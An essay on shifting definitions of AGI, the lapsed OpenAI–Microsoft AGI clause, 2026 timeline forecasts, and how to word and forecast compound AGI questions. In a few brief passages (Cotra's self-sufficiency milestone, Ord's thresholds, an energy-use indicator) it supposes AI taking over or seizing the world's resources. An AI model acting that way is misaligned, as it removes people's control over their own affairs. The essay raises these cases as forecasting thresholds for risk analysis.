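Casar's "skinny bill" would replace a ban on superintelligence with a ban on one way of reaching it. Similarly, many researchers and forecasters now prefer to name a narrower achievement than the older milestone of human-level AI, such as automating AI research, and say what they expect to follow from it.

The original milestone covered all human work. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. "Any" here means "every", so his forecast is an all-of definition that includes bricklaying as well as bookkeeping.

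By 1985 machines were nowhere near this. Researchers had built only narrow AI, in which each program did one thing, such as playing backgammon. According to Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the idea, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, partly to distinguish their goal from narrow AI. Goertzel's definition required some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including ones unknown to the system when it was created. It didn't mention jobs or human performance.

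Other researchers kept the comparison with people but relaxed it. Nils Nilsson, another AI pioneer, proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably, which gives a scale instead of a threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom required machines to handle only "most" professions. OpenAI's 2018 charter also uses "most", but its definition covers only economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

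| Definition | How much AI must do | Compared with | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Any work, meaning all of it | A person | Counts |
| Nick Bostrom, for expert surveys | Most professions | A typical person | Counts if the profession needs it |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not excluded |
| Google DeepMind | Most cognitive tasks | "Humans" | Doesn't count |
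| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | All cognitive capabilities | "Humans" | Doesn't count |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | Complex problems in "many fields" | "Human level" | Not stated |

None of these is an any-of definition, though "many fields" could be a small fraction of all fields. The word "humans" is almost as vague as "many". If Hassabis means everything that any human mind has ever done, a system has to match the greatest physicists and composers, but it has to do far less if he means what a typical person can do.

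Sun concludes that definitions have become more measurable, practical and achievable over the past half-century. Some researchers resisted the trend. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn skills outside its training data. That definition has no list of tasks, so a system could do a lot of paid work without meeting it.

### Why the definitions once seemed interchangeable

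In a 2026 post, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that these differences used to matter little. People could imagine AI improving smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person. If AI improved that way, a system that reached human level at most cognitive tasks would soon reach it at all of them, and would be able to do most paid work at about the same time.

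Toner compares AGI to a cloud. When it was far away, it was useful to point towards it, and nobody needed to say which part they meant. The best AI systems are now inside it, meeting some definitions of AGI and falling well short of others. Because their abilities are so uneven, she expects big gaps between the dates when they meet the various definitions.

Definitions of AGI can be combined into milestones in the same way as abilities. Meeting at least one person's definition is an any-of milestone, and meeting everyone's is an all-of milestone. Toner notes that serious people have said AGI arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others say it is still a decade or more away. If each group is right by its own definition, the two milestones are at least ten years apart.

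Different definitions can't explain all of that spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel worked from one detailed definition, and the median expert's dates still spanned decades. People who agreed on one meaning of AGI would still be very unsure when to expect it, but they would know that their disagreement was about AI rather than the definition.

### What "most economically valuable work" counts

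OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, someone has to decide what "most" counts. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in four occupations, each with ten tasks that take equal time and earn equal pay.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Tasks AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 20 | $150,000 | 9 of 10 |
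| Accountant | 20 | $100,000 | 8 of 10 |
| Nurse | 30 | $60,000 | 2 of 10 |
| Builder | 30 | $50,000 | 0 of 10 |

The same AI passes or fails depending on the unit.

| What "most" counts | AI's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 48% | No |
| Hours worked | 40% | No |
| Wages | 56% | Yes |
| Whole occupations | 0% | No |

Counting wages favours AI here because it is best at the highest-paid work. If whole occupations are counted instead, AI must be able to do all the tasks in an occupation for it to count. Even software engineering doesn't qualify, because AI can't do one in ten of its tasks.

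A count based on current wages can also fall even if AI loses no abilities. If AI became so cheap that software engineers' pay fell to $50,000, their work would make up less of the total, and AI's share of wages would drop from 56% to 45%. AI would then no longer meet the definition.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives the company's definition as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work at least as well as people. With "all" in place of "most", AI in the example would have to match the nurses and builders too, and it would no longer matter whether work is measured in tasks, hours or wages.

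### How OpenAI and Microsoft would have declared AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the term "AGI". Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the arrangement from its start to its apparent end.

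The charter's definition was too vague for a contract. According to documents reported by The Information, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Because this test measures profit rather than a list of abilities, a system that was outstanding at one lucrative job could in principle pass while failing at nearly everything else.

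The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

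A panel needs a standard to apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for publishing no clear definition, no criteria and no information about who would sit on the panel. In February 2026 the two companies said the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for confirming that AGI had been reached had not changed.

Two months later they dropped the arrangement. Under the current terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, the company pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reported its removal.

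The change affects how much suspicion OpenAI's later statements deserve. While the clause was still in force, Sun wrote that many people thought it gave the company a reason to declare AGI early. When Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, the published terms no longer gave OpenAI anything to gain from Microsoft by saying so, though it still had a product to sell. Days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Ainauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

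### Claims that AGI has arrived

Toner mentions people who use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 with access to tools, a combination that has existed since April 2025. That usage depends mostly on the word "general". o3 could attempt almost any question in text, which no narrow program could, but it was much worse than people at many tasks. Toner thinks ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful sense in 2022, and that people should have stopped using the term then.

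Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, pointing out that Opus 4.5 still couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

A single failure can refute a claim that AI can do all work, but it can't refute a claim about most work. Cotra makes a stronger point in a footnote, which says that AI agents do worse than people on long, open-ended projects because they lag behind at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. If such projects make up a large part of valuable work, Opus 4.5 fell short of "most", but Ball may have been right if work is counted in short tasks. Cotra and Ball could disagree while using the same definition because it doesn't specify the unit for counting work.

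The weakness Cotra described had not gone away by the following summer. In July 2026, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* listed AI's trouble running a business among the year's main pieces of evidence. Experimenters had tested AI on simulated vending machines, live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

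Brockman's claim about GPT-6 Astra is harder to match to a definition, because he offered several in the same week. Axios reported that he told reporters the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". His comments to Forlini linked the start of the AGI era to computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does. Computer use gives a model access to a very wide range of work, which is a good reason to call it general, but it doesn't show how well the model does that work.

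The third version comes from Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, in which Brockman says that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a k-of-n definition in which the items are people, and a system meets it by satisfying more than half of them, each by their own standard. Brockman could therefore be right even if nearly half of all people correctly said that the system wasn't what they meant by AGI. Nobody appears to have asked a representative group of people what their thresholds are. Astra is not close to meeting this definition if most people imagine something like Simon's machine, which could also build a wall.

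Brockman's interviewer had a different standard, whether a model can keep learning. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or in written notes, and that notes had worked far better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Graders who apply the ten-domain definition must also decide whether saved notes count as memory.

Brockman also admitted that OpenAI had been wrong about how AGI would arrive. Its founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but he told Forlini that AGI had come in bits and pieces. Sun had predicted something similar. She expected a company to declare AGI, people to argue online about whether it counted, and the world to look much the same the next day.

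### Milestones that name a consequence

Toner thinks people use "AGI" for two purposes. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go. For that, she suggests saying "far more capable than what we have today" instead, or "superintelligence", which is still distant enough to be a useful way to indicate a direction. The other is to predict that the world will change once AI reaches some level. For that, she recommends naming the ability that would cause the change and explaining why it would.

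She gives four examples. Fully automated AI research could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. AI as adaptable as people could cause huge and permanent job losses. AI that could sustain itself would no longer need people. Finally, AI might become conscious, which doesn't depend on how much work it can do but would change how people ought to treat it.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | What it can still lack |
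|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Everything AI researchers do, including choosing experiments and running long, messy projects | Law, medicine and most other professions, and manual skill |
| AI as adaptable as people | Learn unfamiliar work about as readily as a person | Any particular skill before it starts to learn |
| Self-sufficient AI | Run and rebuild its own mines, power stations, chip factories and robots | Anything it doesn't need to survive, such as teaching children |
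| One-day AGI, on a scale by task length | Beat most experts at most cognitive tasks they can do in a day | Longer projects, a minority of the shorter tasks, and all physical work |

The adaptability milestone describes nearly the opposite of current systems, which have a huge range of skills but learn little that lasts from their work. It is close to Chollet's definition of AGI. Toner expects permanent job losses, presumably because people who lose their jobs to a machine usually move to other work, and an AI this adaptable could learn the new work too.

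### The AI Futures Project's sequence

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides the automation of research and what follows it into several steps. The steps begin with the Automated Coder and end with superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone doesn't cover the rest of research, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing. The next milestone that matters most for the project's forecasts is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ a team of the world's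 best human researchers working without AI.

Both definitions replace a list of abilities with a choice, so nobody has to list every task in AI research or say how many of them AI must master. But a choice also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The project describes the Automated Coder as full automation of coding, which sounds like an all-of condition. A company might prefer its AI to its engineers long before AI could do all coding, if the AI wrote code a hundred times faster and failed at only a few kinds of task. And because no company has to make the choice, outsiders can't observe when its preference changes.

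The project's forecasts have changed a lot in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had a median of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder. In August, he gave an even chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, which was sooner than any of his colleagues expected. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress substantially. Their new date for replacing researchers is therefore earlier than Kokotajlo's April date for replacing programmers. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

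Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's November estimate for Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the doubling in the company's pace, which the project converts into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. That is five months ahead of the project's own AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story of how AI might develop. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

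The strongest reason for doubt is that the last part of research to be automated may be unlike the rest. Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of AI research, and takes up less of researchers' time as AI takes it over. He thinks some messy, long-running tasks could lag behind coding by many years. He was speaking in July, before METR published its estimate, but a doubling of speed fits his view. AI can double the pace of research by doing most of the work very fast, but to reach the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, it must also be able to replace people in the remaining work.

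### AI that could survive without people

Cotra's preferred milestone is a self-sufficient population of AI systems, one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs might rely on more efficient software, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, construct buildings and power stations, and repair everything that wore out.

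This milestone restores the physical work that most definitions of AGI had dropped. It also requires every ability the AIs need to keep running, because a population of AIs that could do everything except maintain a power grid would shut down. Different systems can supply these abilities, so one AI could design the chips and another could operate the robots.

The milestone depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. Even if AI could run power stations, the AI population would not be self-sufficient while humans still ran all of them. Cotra accepts this because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. Anyone who thinks factories and power companies will take decades to change should give a much later date, even if they agree with her about the technology.

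In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050, although the panel's definition leaves out physical work. Cotra therefore expects AI to meet a harder condition about fourteen years before these experts expect it to meet an easier one. Changing the milestone makes this disagreement obvious but doesn't reduce it. Cotra says many people who think we already have AGI would find her forecast crazy, which she considers an advantage of the milestone.

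Her milestone is also a poor warning sign on its own. She notes that AI could perhaps take over the world while still depending on people for physical labour, and that developers shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

### A scale by task length

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested replacing the single threshold with a scale. A system is a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to write short articles and do most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI has to supervise large projects. Ngo thought the systems of the time were one-second AGIs and nearly one-minute AGIs, and that one-hour AGIs were a couple of years away.

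The scale makes a forecast such as "AGI in 2028" more informative, because the forecaster has to specify a task length. The scale works best if AI reaches a given length in every field at about the same time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Yet leading models still made mistakes on pictures that a person can take in at a glance. The word "most" means that a few such failures don't disqualify a system, but a single value of t can't describe a model that is far along the scale in software and near the start in event planning.

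Wiblin gives METR's rule of thumb for software tasks at the length where a model succeeds half the time: the model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Reaching a 12-hour average therefore doesn't mean that a model can do most 12-hour tasks reliably. METR also bases task lengths on how long they take people who are new to the software. Someone who already knew it might need only a tenth as long for some tasks, so a "20-hour" task could take two hours for the employee the AI is supposed to replace.

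### The case for keeping one term

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed keeping AGI as a single milestone, defined by a minimum level across a range of abilities, and describing a system's strongest abilities separately. This would stop a company from declaring AGI because of one spectacular skill. It would also preserve a name for AI with no serious gaps, which Toner's replacements give up. A system could automate AI research and still be useless in a hospital, and it would be odd to have no simple way to say so. But people haven't agreed on which abilities to include or how high the minimum should be, and the proposal only works if they do.

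A reader of Toner's post objects for a different reason. He remembers AGI having a fairly standard meaning a decade ago, namely being at least as good as the average person at every task, and he blames people who gain from claiming success for loosening it. He argues that abandoning the word rewards them and that they will loosen its replacements too, as he thinks is already happening to "superintelligence". The history only partly supports him, since Goertzel, Nilsson and Bostrom had used quite different standards long before any company could plausibly claim to have met them.

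The new milestones are vague in places. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear what length of software task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. It has since tried other indicators, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. A reader of the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether its milestone for AI that beats top experts includes visual skills, which are among the skills most likely to arrive last. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient, because people will still be doing odd jobs and it won't be clear how hard those people would be to replace.

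This vagueness is less damaging if the milestone is defined by a consequence. During Cotra's uncertain period, people could investigate which jobs humans still did and how long the machines would last without human help. Brockman and his critics have no equivalent question, because nothing in particular is supposed to happen when a model crosses most people's threshold for AGI.

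## Writing and forecasting a compound AGI question

The writer of a new question can start from the decision the answer should inform, then choose wording to fit it. An any-of definition suits an early warning, which is useful only while people can still act on it. An all-of definition suits a claim that AI can fully replace people, since a hospital whose machine can do nine-tenths of a nurse's job still needs nurses. A k-of-n definition or a score is better for measuring progress, because people can follow a count as it rises, whereas the other two rules give only one date.

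### Choosing a rule by the cost of error

Any rule may signal too early or too late for its purpose, and the relative cost of these errors suggests how many items to require. Suppose a government wants to respond to some ability that it can't test directly, and plans to act when AI reaches a milestone. Acting when AI lacks the ability is a false alarm, with cost a. Not acting when AI has the ability is a miss, with cost b. If the chance that AI has the ability is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a and waiting has an expected cost of p × b. Acting is cheaper once

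p > a / (a + b)

As an invented example, suppose the chance is 15% when AI has one of five listed items, and rises to 30%, 55%, 75% and 97% as AI gains the other four.

| Relative cost | Act once the chance exceeds | Items to require |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm | 10% | One of five |
| Both errors cost the same | 50% | Three of five |
| A false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss | 90% | All five |

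The first row might apply to a warning about biological weapons, and the last to a ministry that will close its medical schools once AI can do a doctor's whole job. The answer depends on the items as well as the costs. If the first item raised the chance to only 2%, which is plausible for a trait as broad as the ability to deceive humans, it would not justify action even in the first row.

### Measurable events and important ones

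The event that matters most for a decision is often hard to measure. In *Broad timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, focuses on AI that changes civilisation dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because many plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

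A reader of *Broad timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these events are vague too. People could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over, and it is unclear how to tell someone permanently unemployable from someone merely out of work. The reader wanted milestones that people could measure without controversy.

Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. One candidate is the year when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. A forecaster who used it would also have to forecast how that year relates to the deadline for making AI safe. The forecast of the year itself would depend heavily on the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep for reasons that have little to do with the danger from AI, such as legal responsibility.

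His point about the last 1% is an objection to the 99% threshold, which makes the question close to an all-of definition. *Best practices for question writing* similarly says that the date when AI can do 100% of jobs may be very different from the date for 99.999%, because of a few odd jobs such as underwater basket weaving. Asking about 80% or 90% of remote jobs would keep the question measurable and make the last few jobs matter much less.

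The need for a second forecast is a stronger objection, but a vague question doesn't remove that need. Each forecaster still has to judge how jobs relate to danger, and when forecasters disagree, readers can't tell whether they disagree about jobs or about how jobs relate to danger.

Loose wording can also obscure the rule. Ord joins his three examples with "or", which makes an any-of definition. But his forecast later in the essay, with a median of 2038, is for AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of progress, which is an all-of definition with two items. Ord calls his definition loose, and the change hardly matters if the events happen close together.

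The three events may not happen together. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Broad timelines* thought they could be years apart, and said that a careful forecast would need three separate but related probability distributions. Another reader replied that AI able to put half of all people out of work and double the pace of progress would also speed up AI research enormously, so it would soon be far more capable than people. The first reader became less sure, but still found it plausible that AI could do most paid work for several years while remaining well below human level at other things. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Ord himself includes the assumption that abilities arrive together in a list of 14 common mistakes.

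A clearly worded question can still miss what the asker wants to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile, with the US Department of Defense required to confirm it. North Korea launched one, but the department would not confirm the details, so the question resolved as "no". The asker had received a useful forecast, but the forecasters who had correctly predicted the launch lost. If they had foreseen the problem, they would have forecast the department's behaviour instead, and the asker would have learned little about missiles.

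Something similar can happen with AGI. When the forecasting group Samotsvety published dates for an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test, a reader of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* complained that edge cases in the definition were driving the forecasts, since judges might still tell an AI from a person long after it had transformed the economy. The reader suggested alternatives, including a question by Matthew Barnett, who also made the 2022 bet: in what year will world energy use first exceed 130% of every earlier year's? This is easy to check, and energy use would rise in an economic boom or if an AI seized the world's resources for itself. But economic effects will probably lag behind the most advanced AI, as the reader acknowledged, so the question would make a poor early warning.

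The best approach is probably to name the important event and ask about several measurable ones. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend this for questions that fail the *clairvoyance test*, meaning that even someone who could see the future couldn't answer them definitively. For instance, a writer who wants to know whether the United States will decline as a world power could ask about its GDP rank, the dollar's role as a reserve currency, and the national debt. For AGI, a writer could also ask how likely the important event is within two years of each measurable one. Gil also favours asking about several stand-ins, but warns that if there are too many questions, forecasters will give each one little attention.

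### Choosing and wording the items

The rule determines which items belong on the list. Every item in an all-of definition should be necessary, so that AI lacking only that ability would still fall short of the purpose. Every item in an any-of definition should be enough by itself to justify the warning. The items in a k-of-n definition should be about equally important and draw on different abilities. If five of them were variants of one coding test, AI would probably pass them all in the same year, and a count of five would exaggerate its range of abilities.

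The next step is to replace each nested condition with a number. "Can do AI research" could become "succeeds at 16 of these 20 research tasks". Two rules in Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* help here. A question shouldn't depend on a link to another question, because this hides conditions from forecasters. And its headline shouldn't make a stronger or weaker claim than its criteria, so a question with four tests shouldn't have the title "When will AGI arrive?"

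A single-system clause makes sense if the claim is that AI is general or can replace a whole worker. It is usually a mistake in a warning about danger, because several specialised systems can do damage together. A writer who includes the clause should say whether a system may use other programs, including ones it writes during a test, and whether its developer may retrain it between tests.

Someone also has to run each test, or an item could remain untested for years. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about when AI will be superhuman at Angry Birds. There was so little interest in the yearly contest that the answer depended on whether a capable team tried, not on how hard the game was. Similarly, a trader commenting on *In what year will we have AGI* wanted to drop the Turing test because nobody would run a version elaborate enough to be fair.

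If only a few people can produce the evidence that decides a question, they can influence the result. Gil mentions a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone paid him to delete tweets, and traders won or lost thousands of dollars. An AI company's employees could bet on an AGI question and then decide whether to publish a test score. An independent tester with funding that lasts until the question resolves would reduce this risk.

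The wording of a question can't anticipate everything that may happen in ten years. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* contrasts writing the details in advance with stating general principles and a procedure for settling details later. A long-running AGI question needs some of both. A trusted judge can follow the spirit of a question when its wording turns out badly, but if the judge is unpredictable, forecasters have to predict the judge's decisions as well as AI progress. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. For its most important questions, it appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

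### When a test goes out of use

AI tests seldom stay in use as long as AGI questions stay open. A test is *saturated* when leading systems all score too highly for it to distinguish them, and *retired* when nobody runs it any more. Saturation alone is not a problem for the question, since it usually means that AI can pass the test, but it often leads to retirement. The question writer can then substitute another test, drop the item or annul the whole question.

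If a question's source becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, Metaculus administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent unless the question rules this out. But AI tests seldom have equivalents. Researchers often write a successor because the old test has become too easy, so switching to it makes the milestone harder to reach. An all-of question that always switched to the newest version might never resolve.

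Dropping the item avoids this problem but changes the rule. In a k-of-n definition, someone must also decide whether to lower k. On the invented list, abilities A to E arrive in 2024, 2025, 2025, 2027 and 2034, so a four-of-five milestone arrives in 2027. If the test for A disappears and the milestone still requires four abilities, it now requires E and moves to 2034. Lowering k to three keeps it at 2027.

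Annulment cancels the question without scoring anyone. Metaculus uses it when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed, and resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear. Annulment is fair to people who reasonably read the text in different ways, but it wastes years of forecasts. Gil points out that the risk of annulment also discourages people from taking part.

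A writer can avoid much of this by naming a harder test of the same ability in advance and counting a pass on it as a pass on the original. Failing the harder test should not count as failing the original. If no harder test exists but AI has already passed the item, dropping the item does little harm. If AI hasn't passed it, the writer can close the old question to new forecasts, score it later by its original text, and open a new question with better wording. If nobody can ever run the old test again, the only fair result is to annul the question.

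### The removal test

Before publishing a question, the writer should check whether its forecast date depends on the whole list or mostly on one item. In the *removal test*, the writer deletes each item in turn and sees how far the date moves. If deleting one item moves the date by years, the question is mostly about that item.

| Item deleted | All-of | Any-of | One exception allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
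| None | 2034 | 2024 | 2027 |
| A (2024) | 2034 | 2025 | 2027 |
| B (2025) | 2034 | 2024 | 2027 |
| C (2025) | 2034 | 2024 | 2027 |
| D (2027) | 2034 | 2024 | 2025 |
| E (2034) | **2027** | 2024 | 2025 |

The last column starts as four of five and becomes three of four after a deletion.

The all-of version fails the test. Deleting E moves that version's date from 2034 to 2027, and deleting any other item doesn't change it, so a more accurate title would be "When will AI be able to do E?" Deleting any one item moves the dates of the other two versions by at most two years.

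The test also works with probabilities. Suppose the five chances are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, as in the earlier calculations. Deleting E then raises the chance of the all-of milestone from 0.18 to 0.62 if the items are independent, and from 0.30 to 0.80 if they arrive in a fixed order. Deleting D raises the independent figure only to 0.23 and leaves the fixed-order figure at 0.30.

When two items arrive late, deleting only one may barely move the all-of date. If a sixth ability arrived in 2033, deleting E would move the date by only one year, and the question would appear to pass. The writer should therefore also try deleting the latest two or three items together.

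A list can fail the test and still be right. If the purpose is to know when AI can replace people completely, and this requires E, E belongs on the list. But readers need to know that the forecast is mostly about E, and the simplest way to tell them is to publish a date for each item beside the compound date. Readers who prefer a different rule can then estimate their own date, and forecasters can see which items they disagree about. Metaculus lets writers put related questions on a single page as a *question group*.

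Each date should come with a range. Ord says that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the prediction has failed. A reader of *Broad timelines* suggested giving three dates, for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance.

### One question in three versions

The sample question below is about remote office work. Its pass marks are only illustrations, and the writer would need to try the tests on people first.

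> This question resolves when one AI system passes **[at least one / at least four / all five]** of these tests. To pass, it must do at least as well as the median of 20 paid professionals who take the same test.
>
> 1. Software: repair 100 faults in unfamiliar programs.
> 2. Accounts: prepare a year's accounts for each of 20 small firms.
> 3. Vision: answer 200 questions about new diagrams, plans and videos.
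> 4. Learning on the job: receive 50 corrections in one month and apply them without reminders in the next.
> 5. Projects: organise ten conferences remotely, each over three months, with the clients judging the results.
>
> The same version of the system must pass every test that counts. It may use tools that its developer sells with it and programs that it writes during a test. The developer may not retrain it between tests. No test may cost more than the professionals' pay for doing it.
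>
> [Named institute] will write new tasks and run all five tests once a year on the three highest-ranked systems in [named index].
>
> The question resolves to the date when the developer first offered the successful version to customers. If no version offered by December 31, 2040 succeeds, it resolves as "after 2040", even if the reason is a legal ban.
>
> If the institute retires a test, a pass on the harder test named in the appendix counts instead. If nobody can run either test, Metaculus will annul the question unless a system has already passed the required number of tests.

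| Version | Headline | What the date would tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | When will an AI system match professionals on at least one of five remote-work tests? | When AI first reaches professional level in one of these areas, but nothing about the other four |
| Four of five | When will one AI system match professionals on at least four of five remote-work tests? | When one system covers most of this range, possibly with one serious gap |
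| All-of | When will one AI system match professionals on all five remote-work tests? | When one system has no gap among these five, though it may have gaps elsewhere |

With these items, the any-of version would be a poor early warning. AI agents can already complete many large software tasks, so a system might pass the software test in the first year. A useful warning would need harder items, or items more closely tied to a particular danger.

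The date for the all-of version would probably depend on either learning on the job or projects, the two abilities where Cotra found AI agents weakest. The four-of-five version requires at least one of those two, so its date might not be much earlier. Testers are also most likely to abandon the conference test, because it is slow and expensive.

Before launch, the writer could offer a reward to anyone who finds a way to meet the question's wording but not its purpose. Gil says the prediction market Polymarket has offered hundreds of dollars for such flaws. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. If the US government took over Ford for reasons to do with cars, the question might resolve as "yes" because Ford also researched self-driving. After launch, a companion question can show how much doubt remains, as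 the one on Manifold does for the general Metaculus question.

### From item forecasts to a compound forecast

A forecaster answering an all-of question should first estimate each item's chance of arriving by a given year, then order the items from earliest to latest. The last item needs the most work, because the whole list can't be more likely to arrive by that year than the last item is.

The forecaster then has to judge how much the items depend on each other. They can do this by estimating the chance that all the other items have arrived if the last one has, without estimating a correlation. On the invented list, E has a chance of 0.3. If E has arrived, the chance that the other four have too would be 0.62 if the items were independent, and 1 if they arrived in a fixed order ending with E. Someone who thinks AI abilities mostly rise together might choose 0.95, which makes the chance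 of all five 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.285.

Metaculus could help collect such judgements through its *conditional pairs*, in which forecasters estimate the chance of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. Someone might give E a 36% chance by 2030 if D has arrived by then, and 5% if it hasn't. Nearly equal answers would imply that the forecaster considers the two nearly independent. The answers can also be checked against the forecaster's separate estimate for E. If D has an 80% chance, that estimate should be 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 30%.

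If the question requires a single system to have every ability, the forecaster also needs the chance that one does, given that each ability exists in some system. The forecaster can get a date by repeating the calculation for several different years. The figures in this example are invented.

| By the end of | E has arrived | The other four have, if E has | One system has all five, if all exist | Chance of the milestone |
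|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 2034 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 2038 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 2042 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The milestone's chance passes 50% in about 2036, two years after E's. If the last column were ever higher than E's column, the forecaster would have made a mistake.

For a k-of-n question, the forecaster can start from the chance of the k-th most likely item. In the four-of-five case this is D, with a chance of 0.80 by 2030. If the items were independent, the chance of getting at least four would be 0.71. Someone who expects strong dependence would choose a figure between the two, nearer to 0.80. For an any-of question, the forecaster can start from the most likely item and adjust upwards.

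How much a forecaster should allow for resolution delay depends on the question's wording. At Metaculus, a question about when something will happen normally resolves to the date when the event met the criteria, even if the evidence came later. The sample question works the same way, so slow testing would delay the announcement but not change the date. If a question instead requires published evidence by a deadline, the forecaster should multiply the milestone's probability by the chance that the evidence will have been published by then. With a 0.7 chance of published results by the end of 2030, a probability of 0.23 would fall to 0.16.

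Forecasters also need to know whether a question is about when AI *could* exist or when it *will*. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Ord worries that many people forecast when developers could build advanced AI if they wanted to. If a moratorium then prevented it, those people might say their forecast had been right. Ord thinks most people need to know when such systems will exist, because a moratorium would give researchers more time to find safer methods. Wiblin pays more attention to technical feasibility because it sets a deadline for deciding whether to go ahead.

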